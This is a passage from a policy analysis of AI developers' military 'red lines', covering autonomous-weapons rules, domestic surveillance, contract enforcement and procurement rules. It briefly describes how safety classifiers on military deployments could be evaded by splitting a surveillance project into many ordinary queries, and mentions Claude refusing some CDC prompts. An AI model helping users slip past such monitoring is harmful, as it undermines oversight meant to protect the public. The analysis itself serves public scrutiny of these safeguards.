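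- Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models forbade military and espionage uses, but in November 2024 Meta opened the models to American defence agencies and their contractors. The ban is therefore not a red line in the sense used here.
- xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, which leaves the law as the main limit.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

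OpenAI's contract cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The directive sorts weapons by what the operator still does once the weapon is active. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator and choose when to fire. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets with no further input. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, where a person can watch and stop an attack, but the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing.

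The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It might be enough for a commander to decide where to release a group of armed drones, what kind of vehicle they can attack and for how long. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Emil Michael, now under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who must approve development. Supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in an emergency.

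OpenAI's contract limits autonomous weapons only where some rule "requires human control", so how much it forbids depends on what human control means. If the term means that a person approves each target, the Pentagon's directive never requires it, and the clause may forbid almost nothing. If it means the appropriate judgment that the directive does require, the clause forbids only what the directive already forbids.

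OpenAI argues that the Pentagon can't loosen these terms by changing its policies, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. In the language OpenAI has published, the only dated policy is the directive, which appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" with no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it means the policy in force at the time.

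### A drone strike from detection to firing

Suppose a drone patrols enemy territory and sends video to a command post, where officers want to destroy mobile missile launchers. They could use an AI model for any of the steps below. The table compares each step with Anthropic's limit as Amodei defined it, OpenAI's published contract language and the reported wording of Google's contract.

| What the model does | Anthropic | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract |
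|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the video and flags vehicles | Within the line | Within the line | Within the line |
| Identifies a launcher and tracks it | Within the line | Within the line | Within the line |
| Ranks launchers and recommends which to strike, and an officer decides | Within the line | Within the line | Within the line if the officer's oversight is "appropriate" |
| Chooses when to fire at a launcher that an officer selected | Within the line | Within the line | Probably within the line |
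| Selects launchers and fires while an officer watches and can stop it | Unclear | Over the line only if law or policy requires human control | Depends on what is "appropriate" |
| Selects launchers and fires with nobody watching | Over the line | Over the line only if law or policy requires human control | Over the line |
| Judges from the video whether the strike worked | Within the line | Within the line | Within the line |

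An army could therefore use a model for most of the work of a strike without crossing any of these lines. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites press reports that US Central Command did something similar during the strikes on Iran in March, when it used Claude inside Palantir's Maven platform for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Abiri argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI may identify bombing targets, and that the answer shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

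The row with the watching officer is the hardest to settle. The directive classes such a weapon as autonomous. Amodei's definition covers only weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely", and Anthropic's complaint refers to autonomous warfare "without human oversight". An officer with a stop button provides some oversight, so Anthropic's red line may cover fewer weapons than the Pentagon's category. Wittes asked whether the company would really object to Claude running more fully autonomous defences against drones and missiles. Those weapons target machines, though falling debris regularly kills people.

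Wittes also suspects that the ban on fully autonomous weapons covers nothing the military does now, since it keeps a human in the loop. *Pentagon Designates Anthropic*, from the cybersecurity site The Hacker News, reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in deploying autonomous weapons without human involvement. The ban doesn't cover research either. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable, but the Pentagon didn't accept.

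OpenAI also argues that a model confined to the cloud can't power an autonomous weapon. This is a good argument for drones that must fly where the enemy jams radio links, but it is weaker where the link works, because a model on a distant server could pick targets and send them to a drone that needs no other instructions. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computer is.

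### The "99 percent autonomous" argument

Critics of the red lines argue that a system can be 99 percent autonomous and still escape the ban on fully autonomous weapons. Software could search surveillance data, confirm targets, track more of them than people could and queue them for attack without breaking the company's promise, as long as a person approved the attack. These critics say armies gain most from automating the work behind ordinary weapons, and that promises about fully autonomous ones draw attention away from that.

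How much human review helps depends on how long reviewers have for each target. In an invented example, a model recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them mistakes. Reviewers with an hour for each target catch 40 of the mistakes, so ten wrong strikes go ahead. Reviewers with a minute for each catch only five, so 45 go ahead. With no reviewers, all 50 do. Anthropic's red line forbids only the system with no reviewers, although the hurried review allows nearly as many wrong strikes.

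Defenders of the line argue that a person who must approve a strike can refuse, and that investigators can later ask that person why it happened. They add that the directive puts the boundary in the same place, at the operator's choice of target. They also argue that any alternative would have its own borderline cases, whether a company banned all military work, banned particular steps or withheld its most capable models.

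These replies show that the human decision is worth protecting, but not that a ban on full autonomy protects it. Amodei justifies the ban by saying that today's models make mistakes that people need to catch. A reviewer with one minute per target can't be relied on to catch them either, so his reason supports a stricter line than Anthropic drew. A company could answer much of the criticism by specifying what the human must do, for instance by requiring that the reviewer look at the original images and have time to reject the recommendation.

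### Which surveillance counts

Wittes points out that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. The Pentagon may lawfully film everyone who approaches its doors and compare their faces with pictures of known terrorists, but it may not intercept Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants. A red line against mass surveillance has to establish which cases between these two it forbids, and three of them are the hardest to classify.

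**Purchased data.** The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei worries that a powerful model could combine these records, each of which may reveal little, into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for millions of people. OpenAI's original contract barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for the Pentagon to do this with some constraints in place. The March amendment names purchased data, but it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits only what the law already does. The more natural reading is that the parties added a sentence on purchased data because the law permits buying it.

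A company can keep a red line against domestic surveillance while its model reads the messages of an entire foreign city. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and *Expanding access to Claude for government*, an older account of Anthropic's government terms, lists uses such as exposing trafficking networks and warning of military activity. OpenAI's clause also leaves out some people inside the United States. It covers "U.S. persons," which in surveillance law generally means citizens and permanent residents, so the student in Chicago probably falls outside it.

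Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad. When an American writes to one of them, the government can collect that message too, which is known as incidental collection. Executive Order 12333, which OpenAI's contract lists among the rules the Pentagon must follow, also governs intelligence collection abroad. Mike Masnick of the site Techdirt called the order one of the largest loopholes for surveilling Americans' communications, The Hacker News reported. OpenAI's amendment forbids "intentional" surveillance, and the government can say that it never intended to collect the American's messages. But an analyst who later asks the model for everything that American wrote is acting deliberately, so the amendment ought to forbid the request. The exclusion of the NSA reduces the problem for as long as it lasts.

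Wittes considered tying the red line to statute, so that Claude could help with Section 702 collection but not with collection under the executive order. He rejected the idea because FISA is mostly about communications and wouldn't cover satellite images, bank transactions, cameras or medical records. He proposed instead that Anthropic ban the covert collection of bulk data on Americans, whatever the type of data, and not restrict the analysis of lawfully acquired data.

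Wittes's version is clearer than Anthropic's, but it would permit the use that worries Amodei most, which is a model piecing together records the government has already lawfully bought. Wittes leaves analysis out because a ban on analysing large datasets about Americans could stop the military from studying disease or from checking where Americans live before it bombs an area. Anthropic's general usage policy exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis from its surveillance ban. With a similar exemption, the red line could allow a model to count the people on each street but forbid it to compile a file on each person.

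### Why "lawful" settles less than it seems to

The Pentagon holds that the law already sets the necessary limits. In January, it issued a memorandum calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Parnell described the request to use Claude for all lawful purposes as simple common sense and said no company should dictate the military's operational decisions.

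One difficulty is that laws cover what lawmakers foresaw. Anthropic told the Pentagon that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", in ways existing law wasn't written to address. Agents once had to choose whom to follow because following people took staff. Buying everyone's records was less worrying when nobody could read them all, so there was no need to forbid it.

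Much of what people call the law on autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy, such as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. The laws of war also apply to these weapons, and Wittes doubts that one with no human in the loop would pass a legal review today. But governments haven't agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and a government that wants to use a particular one has its own lawyers decide first whether it is legal.

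As Wittes notes, a red line that forbids only unlawful surveillance adds nothing to an "all lawful uses" clause. It changes the permitted uses only if it forbids something the law allows. Parnell may be right that elected officials, not companies, should decide what the military does, but who should set the limits is a separate question from whether existing law contains them.

### What Anthropic's government terms leave open

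Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest public account of the terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude. According to Lin, as of January 2026 the usage policy for companies whose platforms supplied Claude to the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (breaking into or disrupting an adversary's computers). It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

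These terms were looser than Anthropic's help page suggests, since the page keeps the ban on "malicious cyber operations" even for government customers. Anthropic may not consider a lawful military operation malicious, but readers of its public pages would not have known that it allowed offensive hacking.

Judge Lin's list doesn't mention target analysis, but the reports about Maven suggest that the military treated it as permitted. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the exceptions concern broad areas of use and that Anthropic has no role in operational decisions. The company therefore claims no right to object to a particular strike.

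The red lines also leave a gap for cyberattacks. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, breaks into an air-defence network and shuts it down without anyone approving each step. OpenAI's clause depends on a requirement for human control, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't impose here because it excludes cyber capabilities. Anthropic's limit would apply only if the agent counts as a weapon or shutting down the network counts as lethal warfare.

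### Michael's claim about weapons and battlefield management

Under Secretary Michael has described Anthropic's terms as much stricter than this. On 20 November 2026 he told CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk because of its terms of service (remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker, 2026). "They say things like, you can't use our software for battlefield management applications," he said. He added that the terms also ruled out weapons development, and asked who supplies the Pentagon if not weapons developers.

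Both bans are in Anthropic's general usage policy, but the battlefield management ban is part of a ban on tracking people and may not stop an officer from using Claude to track friendly vehicles. Michael is right that a missile manufacturer that buys Claude on ordinary commercial terms can't use it to design missiles.

His description doesn't fit the terms Anthropic offered the Pentagon. In the talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions and refused to drop two, a fact Judge Lin listed as undisputed. Those terms would have let the Pentagon use Claude to develop weapons and manage a battlefield, except in projects involving lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Michael himself exchanged draft contract language with Amodei.

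The more generous terms Anthropic offered may no longer be available to anyone in the Pentagon's supply chain. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after designating it a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and a supplier without a special agreement gets the general policy. Michael also cited a federal appeals court, which in September upheld a separate designation from the one Judge Lin struck down. That decision supports his statement that Anthropic is legally a supply chain risk, but the general policy still differs from the terms Anthropic offered.

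The two sets of terms had caused confusion before. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to adapt the model to the agency's mission. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in their case against the company, although it involved neither red line.

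### Could an outsider tell?

One way to judge the wording of a red line is to ask whether an outsider who knew all the facts of a case could tell if the company had crossed it. Outsiders rarely get those facts, but assuming they have them lets us judge the wording separately from the secrecy.

Suppose a model at a guard post selects approaching drones and fires at them, while a soldier has ten seconds to cancel. OpenAI's public red line clearly forbids this, because the model is directing an autonomous weapon. An outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI's contract forbids it without a legal opinion on whether any policy requires human control there. Readers of Anthropic's line would probably disagree about whether the soldier is out of the loop "entirely". Under Google's wording, they would disagree about what is "appropriate".

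Suppose an officer buys location records for 40,000 phones near a protest in Ohio and asks a model which of their owners also visited a certain union office. OpenAI's amended contract clearly covers this case, because it forbids deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data and sets no minimum number of people. Most readers would say the officer had crossed Anthropic's line too, but they would be less sure if the records covered only 40 phones, because Anthropic hasn't said publicly how many people make surveillance "mass".

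Before publishing a red line, a company could give ten lawyers and engineers the same 20 cases, ask each to decide alone whether the line forbids them, and rewrite the line wherever they disagreed. They would often disagree about an "all lawful uses" clause, since every hard case would need a legal opinion. A more precise line on weapons might read: "The model will not send a command to fire unless a named officer has approved that target within the past hour." Anyone with the system's logs could check whether the model had followed it.

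A red line that passes the test can still be lenient. Under that wording, one officer could approve 200 targets in an hour, at 18 seconds each, and an outsider would have to agree that the company had kept its promise. To prevent this, a company would need to add a minimum review time for each target, which an outsider could check in the same logs.

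## What could hold a company to its red line after the model is delivered?

Even a clear red line works only if someone can tell when it is crossed and respond. Once a model runs on a classified military network, its developer may be unable to do either. The company could also drop the red line itself, and an arrangement that stops a customer from ignoring the line may not prevent that.

### Limits that exist only in a contract

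In August 2026, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model. She listed these facts as undisputed.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a dedicated version of Claude, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. After handing the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, Anthropic had no further role in the deployment and couldn't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes step in. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave prompts a risk score. The monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

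The people best placed to notice a breach were therefore the Pentagon's own users and the contractors running the platforms, who had little reason to report one. Anthropic could ask, but the Pentagon held a question against it. Explaining why the company had become a supply chain risk, Under Secretary Michael complained that its leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He apparently meant the executive's question to Palantir about the Maduro raid. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid, and Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it. A supplier won't learn much about how its customer uses its technology if it can only ask third parties and is penalized for asking.

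If Anthropic had found out that an analyst was using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, it could have complained to the partner, which had agreed to the usage policy, or stopped supplying the model. But the copy already on the classified network would have kept working until the Pentagon removed it. Anthropic could also have withheld the next version, which gives a supplier some leverage when models become outdated within months. Suing would have been harder. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a claim about classified surveillance would probably depend on such evidence.

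A contract that binds the Pentagon to Anthropic's limits also doesn't stop Anthropic from giving them up, because it creates no obligation to the public. If Anthropic had offered to delete both limits, the Pentagon would have agreed, and the people the limits protect would have had no say. The public rarely sees these agreements, so a company could drop a limit with almost no consequences until somebody leaked the change.

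A contract that let an outside auditor with security clearance read the risk scores every three months could reduce both problems. The auditor could tell Congress whether users had stayed within the limits and whether the limits had changed, without describing any particular mission. These reviews also couldn't delay an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leadership said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. A military would understandably refuse to seek a supplier's permission during an operation. Claude Gov already recorded the scores, so most of the difficulty would be in agreeing who gets to read them.

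### The layers in OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI argues that its agreement for classified work avoids these weaknesses. In February it criticised other labs for reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, and the court's account of Claude Gov largely supports that criticism. OpenAI claims four protections of its own:

- **Cloud-only delivery.** The models stay on cloud servers.
- **Its own safety systems.** OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, and says this lets it verify independently that nobody has crossed its red lines.
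- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI engineers with security clearance work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers help to improve the system.
- **A right to terminate.** OpenAI can end the contract if the government violates its terms.

With these safeguards in place, OpenAI can notice some misuse and block it without going to court, which Anthropic could not do. It is uncertain how much misuse OpenAI would notice. A classifier would probably catch a request to list everyone who attended a protest, but it could miss the same project if an analyst split it into 50 ordinary database queries. A researcher with access to the logs and enough time might connect the queries. OpenAI's announcement does not include the number of cleared researchers or the share of the traffic they can read.

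Adding layers of safeguards helps most when they miss different things. If classifiers caught 40 percent of misuses, and staff reading a random sample of the logs also caught 40 percent, including 40 percent of those the classifiers missed, together they would catch 64 percent. If the staff read only what the classifiers flagged, the total couldn't rise above 40 percent. An outsider would learn more about OpenAI's safeguards from knowing whether staff read a random sample or only flagged logs than from knowing how many layers there are.

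OpenAI's control of these systems protects the red line only while OpenAI wants to keep that line. The company says it retains "full discretion" over them, so it could loosen the classifiers without the public seeing the change. Cleared staff would know and could tell cleared colleagues, the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee, but they could face prosecution for giving classified details to a newspaper. In the pledge model, an opportunistic firm is deterred by the chance that outsiders will discover its own breach, and OpenAI's safeguards do little to raise that chance.

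The right to terminate has drawn the most doubt. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Duffy accepts that OpenAI's structural limits are "not insignificant". But she argues that only the company's freedom to walk away can force the government to comply with the contract, and Anthropic had assumed it had that freedom too. In February Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it would not accept the two limits. Hegseth responded by announcing that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Duffy concludes that a safety commitment in a military contract is only as reliable as the government's willingness to respect the contract and the contractor.

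She is right that leaving can cost far more than the contract is worth. But losing a supplier hurts the Pentagon too, so the threat to leave still has some force. Duffy quotes a senior defence official who told the news site Axios that Anthropic's tools would be "an enormous pain" to disentangle, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to do it. A company has the most leverage when its model is deeply embedded in military systems and no rival will accept the work on looser terms. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

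A company that can enforce its red line also faces a legal risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, in the September appeals ruling against Anthropic, the majority relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Given that admission, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design the model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised under the contract. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

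OpenAI has far more control than that because it runs its safety systems throughout the deployment. In a dispute with the Pentagon, its power to block requests might support a stronger case for designation than the one against Anthropic. But the Pentagon agreed to the arrangement in writing, so it would be hard to call a block sabotage if the contract plainly allows it. Disputes are more likely over unclear cases, such as whether some policy "requires human control" of a particular weapon.

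Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October court filing that no company can honour a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). While the ruling stands, a developer that wants military customers has a reason to build weaker safeguards.

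### Directors, trustees and staff

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is the company through which OpenAI does business. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A board could cite that purpose to justify refusing to support fully autonomous weapons, or to justify supporting them on the ground that democracies need to be well armed. Courts would probably accept either decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it.

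Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance, and in a private company the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares. At the $380 billion valuation of Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, that stake would be worth $7.6 billion. A company can also give up the status. xAI dropped its equivalent status in Nevada in 2024, which became public only the following year.

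Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, is a further safeguard. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would be able to choose and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They could therefore replace directors who abandoned a red line for money. But the trustees don't vote on individual contracts, so they would have to hear about the change first, and a large enough majority of shareholders can alter the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust makes a quick reversal by new investors less likely, though it protects less against a board that the trustees chose and that has come to see the military work as good for humanity.

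OpenAI's business sits under a nonprofit foundation that appoints its directors. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general decided not to oppose the restructuring that created this arrangement, after OpenAI agreed to conditions. One condition requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. It's unclear whether a contract for surveillance work raises such a question. If it does, the attorney general has a basis for asking OpenAI about its red line. Anthropic's trust doesn't give any outside official that basis.

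Directors could keep these limits after a stock-market listing, although some people expect that they would then owe shareholders the highest possible profit. Delaware law gives directors of ordinary companies wide discretion to turn down business they believe would harm the company in the long run, and directors of a public benefit corporation have even more room. A listing would also make a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests easier to enforce, because holders of $2 million worth of shares could then sue.

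The greater pressure would come from the share price. Managers and staff who are paid partly in shares would see every day what investors thought of a lost contract, and an investor who thought the red line cost too much could campaign for new directors. Anthropic's trust would weaken such a campaign if its powers survived the listing, because ordinary shareholders would not choose most of the board.

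Staff can see more than directors and can act without waiting for a vote. They can refuse an assignment, resign or speak publicly, though their freedom to speak depends partly on their employer. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their equity under their exit papers if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it. Staff also can't object to uses they don't know about. Kirsch complained partly that Google had little visibility into how the Pentagon used its models.

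A resignation can inform outsiders even when the work is secret, because an engineer can leave publicly without describing any operation. A company could make resignations more informative by publishing each year how many cleared safety researchers work on its military contracts and how many left. Sudden departures would give journalists and legislators a reason to ask questions. But this check weakens over time, because people who object to military work leave or never join the team, and those who remain are the least likely to protest if the company loosens its limits.

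### Laws that might reach a broken promise

No American law requires an AI company to have a red line on military use. Several laws affect what a company can say about one, or regulate its models in other ways:

| Rule | What it does | Who can act | Does it reach military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Forbids materially false statements to investors | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Only when a company misdescribes the use |
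| US consumer protection law | Forbids deceptive claims to customers | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Only when a company misdescribes the use |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Require large developers to publish safety frameworks | State attorneys general | Barely, because they target catastrophic risks |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Asks companies for internal controls and outside auditors | Nobody, in law | Only if a company chooses to include it |
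| EU AI Act | Regulates AI systems according to their risks | European and national authorities | No, for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

Laws against false statements punish deception, so they make it legally riskier for a company to abandon a red line secretly than openly. Suppose a company promises in January never to permit mass domestic surveillance. If it meant the promise and announces in June that it has changed its mind, it has probably broken no law. If it instead secretly signs a contract in June that permits the surveillance, and keeps repeating the promise while it sells shares, investors who later lose money may have a claim.

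Investors would still have to prove that the statement mattered to a reasonable investor and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. Courts often dismiss broad language such as "we are committed to responsible AI" as too vague to mislead anyone. A promise that no model will fire a weapon without a named officer's approval would be much easier to test. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague promises, so outsiders should give precise ones more weight. OpenAI ran some risk by stating its limit on autonomous weapons without the condition that the contract attaches to it, but it published the contract language on the same page, which would make a claim of deception difficult.

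Consumer law can turn a public promise into an enforceable duty. Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and accepted an order in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. To bring a similar case over a red line, the FTC would have to pursue a company for services it provided to another part of the federal government. State attorneys general are more independent of Washington, but they too would struggle to get evidence about classified work.

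California's SB 53 comes closest to binding a developer to its published commitments. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law covers events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it doesn't reach the uses in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Its attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to a notice in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

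Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the same rule applied to military limits, a company could still change them, but not quietly, and outsiders could compare its reasons with those it gave when it drew the line. A company could adopt the rule voluntarily by promising this notice in its customer contracts.

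The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is weaker and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Each company would decide whether to make a military red line part of its controls. If it did, an auditor could examine its compliance with that line.

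The EU AI Act's military exemption depends on how a system is used, and it covers private suppliers as well as armies. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The Act also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe, such as documenting how they trained them, but those duties don't include refusing particular military customers or tasks. The law gives Europeans almost no protection from a foreign army's AI.

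### When the government can override the line

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, allows the president to make companies accept government orders and fill them first. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth warned Anthropic that the Pentagon might use the act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk instead, so the warning never led to a court ruling on what the act allows.

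Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regularly established terms of sale, since the usage policy for the Pentagon had always contained them. Under the Commerce Department's rules for these orders, a supplier may generally reject an order if the buyer won't meet such terms, unless the department directs otherwise. Government lawyers could have replied that Anthropic had already relaxed most of its other terms, so these were open to negotiation too. The department could also have directed Anthropic to accept the order. But the government has mostly used the act to get physical goods and industrial capacity, and it's doubtful whether the power to put its orders first also lets it change what a product may be used for.

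How much a government order could achieve depends on whether the limit is in a contract, in classifiers the company runs, or in the model's training. Claude was already on the Pentagon's systems and its limits were in a contract, so a valid order lifting them could have taken effect the same day. OpenAI would have to be made to switch off its classifiers and keep the service running, which requires daily cooperation from engineers who can resign. A limit trained into the model would be harder still to remove, because the government might have to compel the company to train a new model. Apple fought a comparable demand in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone. The FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to do such work.

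An order would also change what a breach reveals about the company. People are unlikely to blame a firm for work the law forces it to do, so an opportunistic firm might welcome an order that brought in revenue without hurting its reputation. Outsiders could learn more from how the firm responded to the order. A sincere firm would be more likely to challenge it in court and tell the public as much as it legally could. A company could promise in advance to do both, which would make silent compliance more damaging to its reputation.

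Purchasing rules can achieve much of the same result without compulsion. In a January memorandum, the Pentagon told officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. A developer that sells directly to the Pentagon has to negotiate an exception, rely on its technical safeguards or do without the contract. OpenAI's agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes" but adds limits, so the instruction left at least some room for bargaining.

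In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a broader clause that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The clause also covered technical safeguards. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) quotes a provision that a system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the supplier's discretionary policies. If the provision had survived, a developer whose model declined lawful surveillance work could have been in breach of contract for enforcing its own red line.

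After objections from industry, GSA published a revised version in June. The licence was still irrevocable, but the government could use the model only for the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order. Under the March wording, an agency that bought a model to summarise letters could have used it for any lawful surveillance. The June wording would require the scope of work to include surveillance, so a supplier with a red line could refuse to sign. Venable therefore advised AI providers concerned about how their models are used to watch how broadly each order describes the work.

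GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it still overrides all of a contractor's commercial agreements wherever they conflict with it. The clause applies to contracts made through GSA, so it can matter when a defence office buys that way, but it doesn't govern agreements the Pentagon negotiates itself, including OpenAI's.

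The final clause also requires records that could expose misuse. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that suppliers must give the government reasonable means of oversight and traceability, and an audit trail when the model works through intermediate steps. As the customer, the agency holds those records. An inspector general or a congressional committee could ask for them, but these terms give the developer no right to check whether the agency crossed the company's red line.

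Resellers make enforcement even harder. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for its AI supplier's compliance with the whole clause, even though its only agreement with that supplier was a standard online form it couldn't negotiate. The final version calls for contractors to use best efforts in checking their subcontractors and still makes them pass down many of the requirements. A small reseller may therefore promise an agency uses that the developer's own terms forbid, and the developer can close the reseller's account only if it finds out.

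## Which companies have kept, loosened or dropped their limits?

Anthropic is the only large American developer that has given up Pentagon work rather than drop a limit, though it loosened most of its rules for government customers and kept only its two red lines. Google and OpenAI removed bans they had published, and Meta exempted American defence users from its ban. xAI seems never to have published a comparable limit.

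| Change | Before | After | Notice | Company's reason | Military business that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | Scattered policies | No AI for weapons that mainly serve to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Public announcement | Powerful technology needs firm standards | Google let its drone-footage contract end |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No harm to people, for example by using the service to "develop or use weapons" | A changelog entry about clearer wording | Simpler rules, with room for some national security work | Partnership with Anduril in late 2024, Pentagon award in July 2025 |
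| Anthropic, June 2024 | One usage policy for all customers | Exceptions for selected agencies, such as foreign intelligence analysis | Public announcement | Useful work for carefully chosen agencies | Claude on Palantir's "secret" platform in late 2024, Pentagon award in July 2025 |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military use or espionage with Llama | Exemption for American defence agencies and their contractors | Public announcement | American security and leadership in AI | Contractors built defence tools on Llama |
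| Google, February 2025 | The 2018 bans on weapons and surveillance | Human oversight, respect for international law, benefits that outweigh risks | A post about updated principles that left out the deletion | AI is now a general-purpose technology, and democracies should lead it | Pentagon award in July 2025, Gemini on the Pentagon's own AI platform in December |
| Anthropic, by January 2026 | The 2024 exceptions | Wider permissions for Pentagon work, including offensive hacking, with two red lines kept | None until the dispute | Support for national defence | Claude was already on classified networks |
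| xAI, February 2026 | No comparable published limit | All lawful purposes | Public agreement, little detail | No detailed explanation | Classified work |
| OpenAI, February to March 2026 | No weapons work under the usage policy | All lawful purposes, with three red lines | Public announcement with contract extracts | Stronger safeguards than earlier classified deals had | Classified work |
| Google, April 2026 | The 2025 principles | Any lawful government purpose, with no veto for Google | No announcement to staff | An extension of an existing contract | Classified work |

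### Google's pledge and its removal

Google published its limits after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's software to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a petition in April 2018 and dozens resigned in May, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. It announced its AI Principles days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

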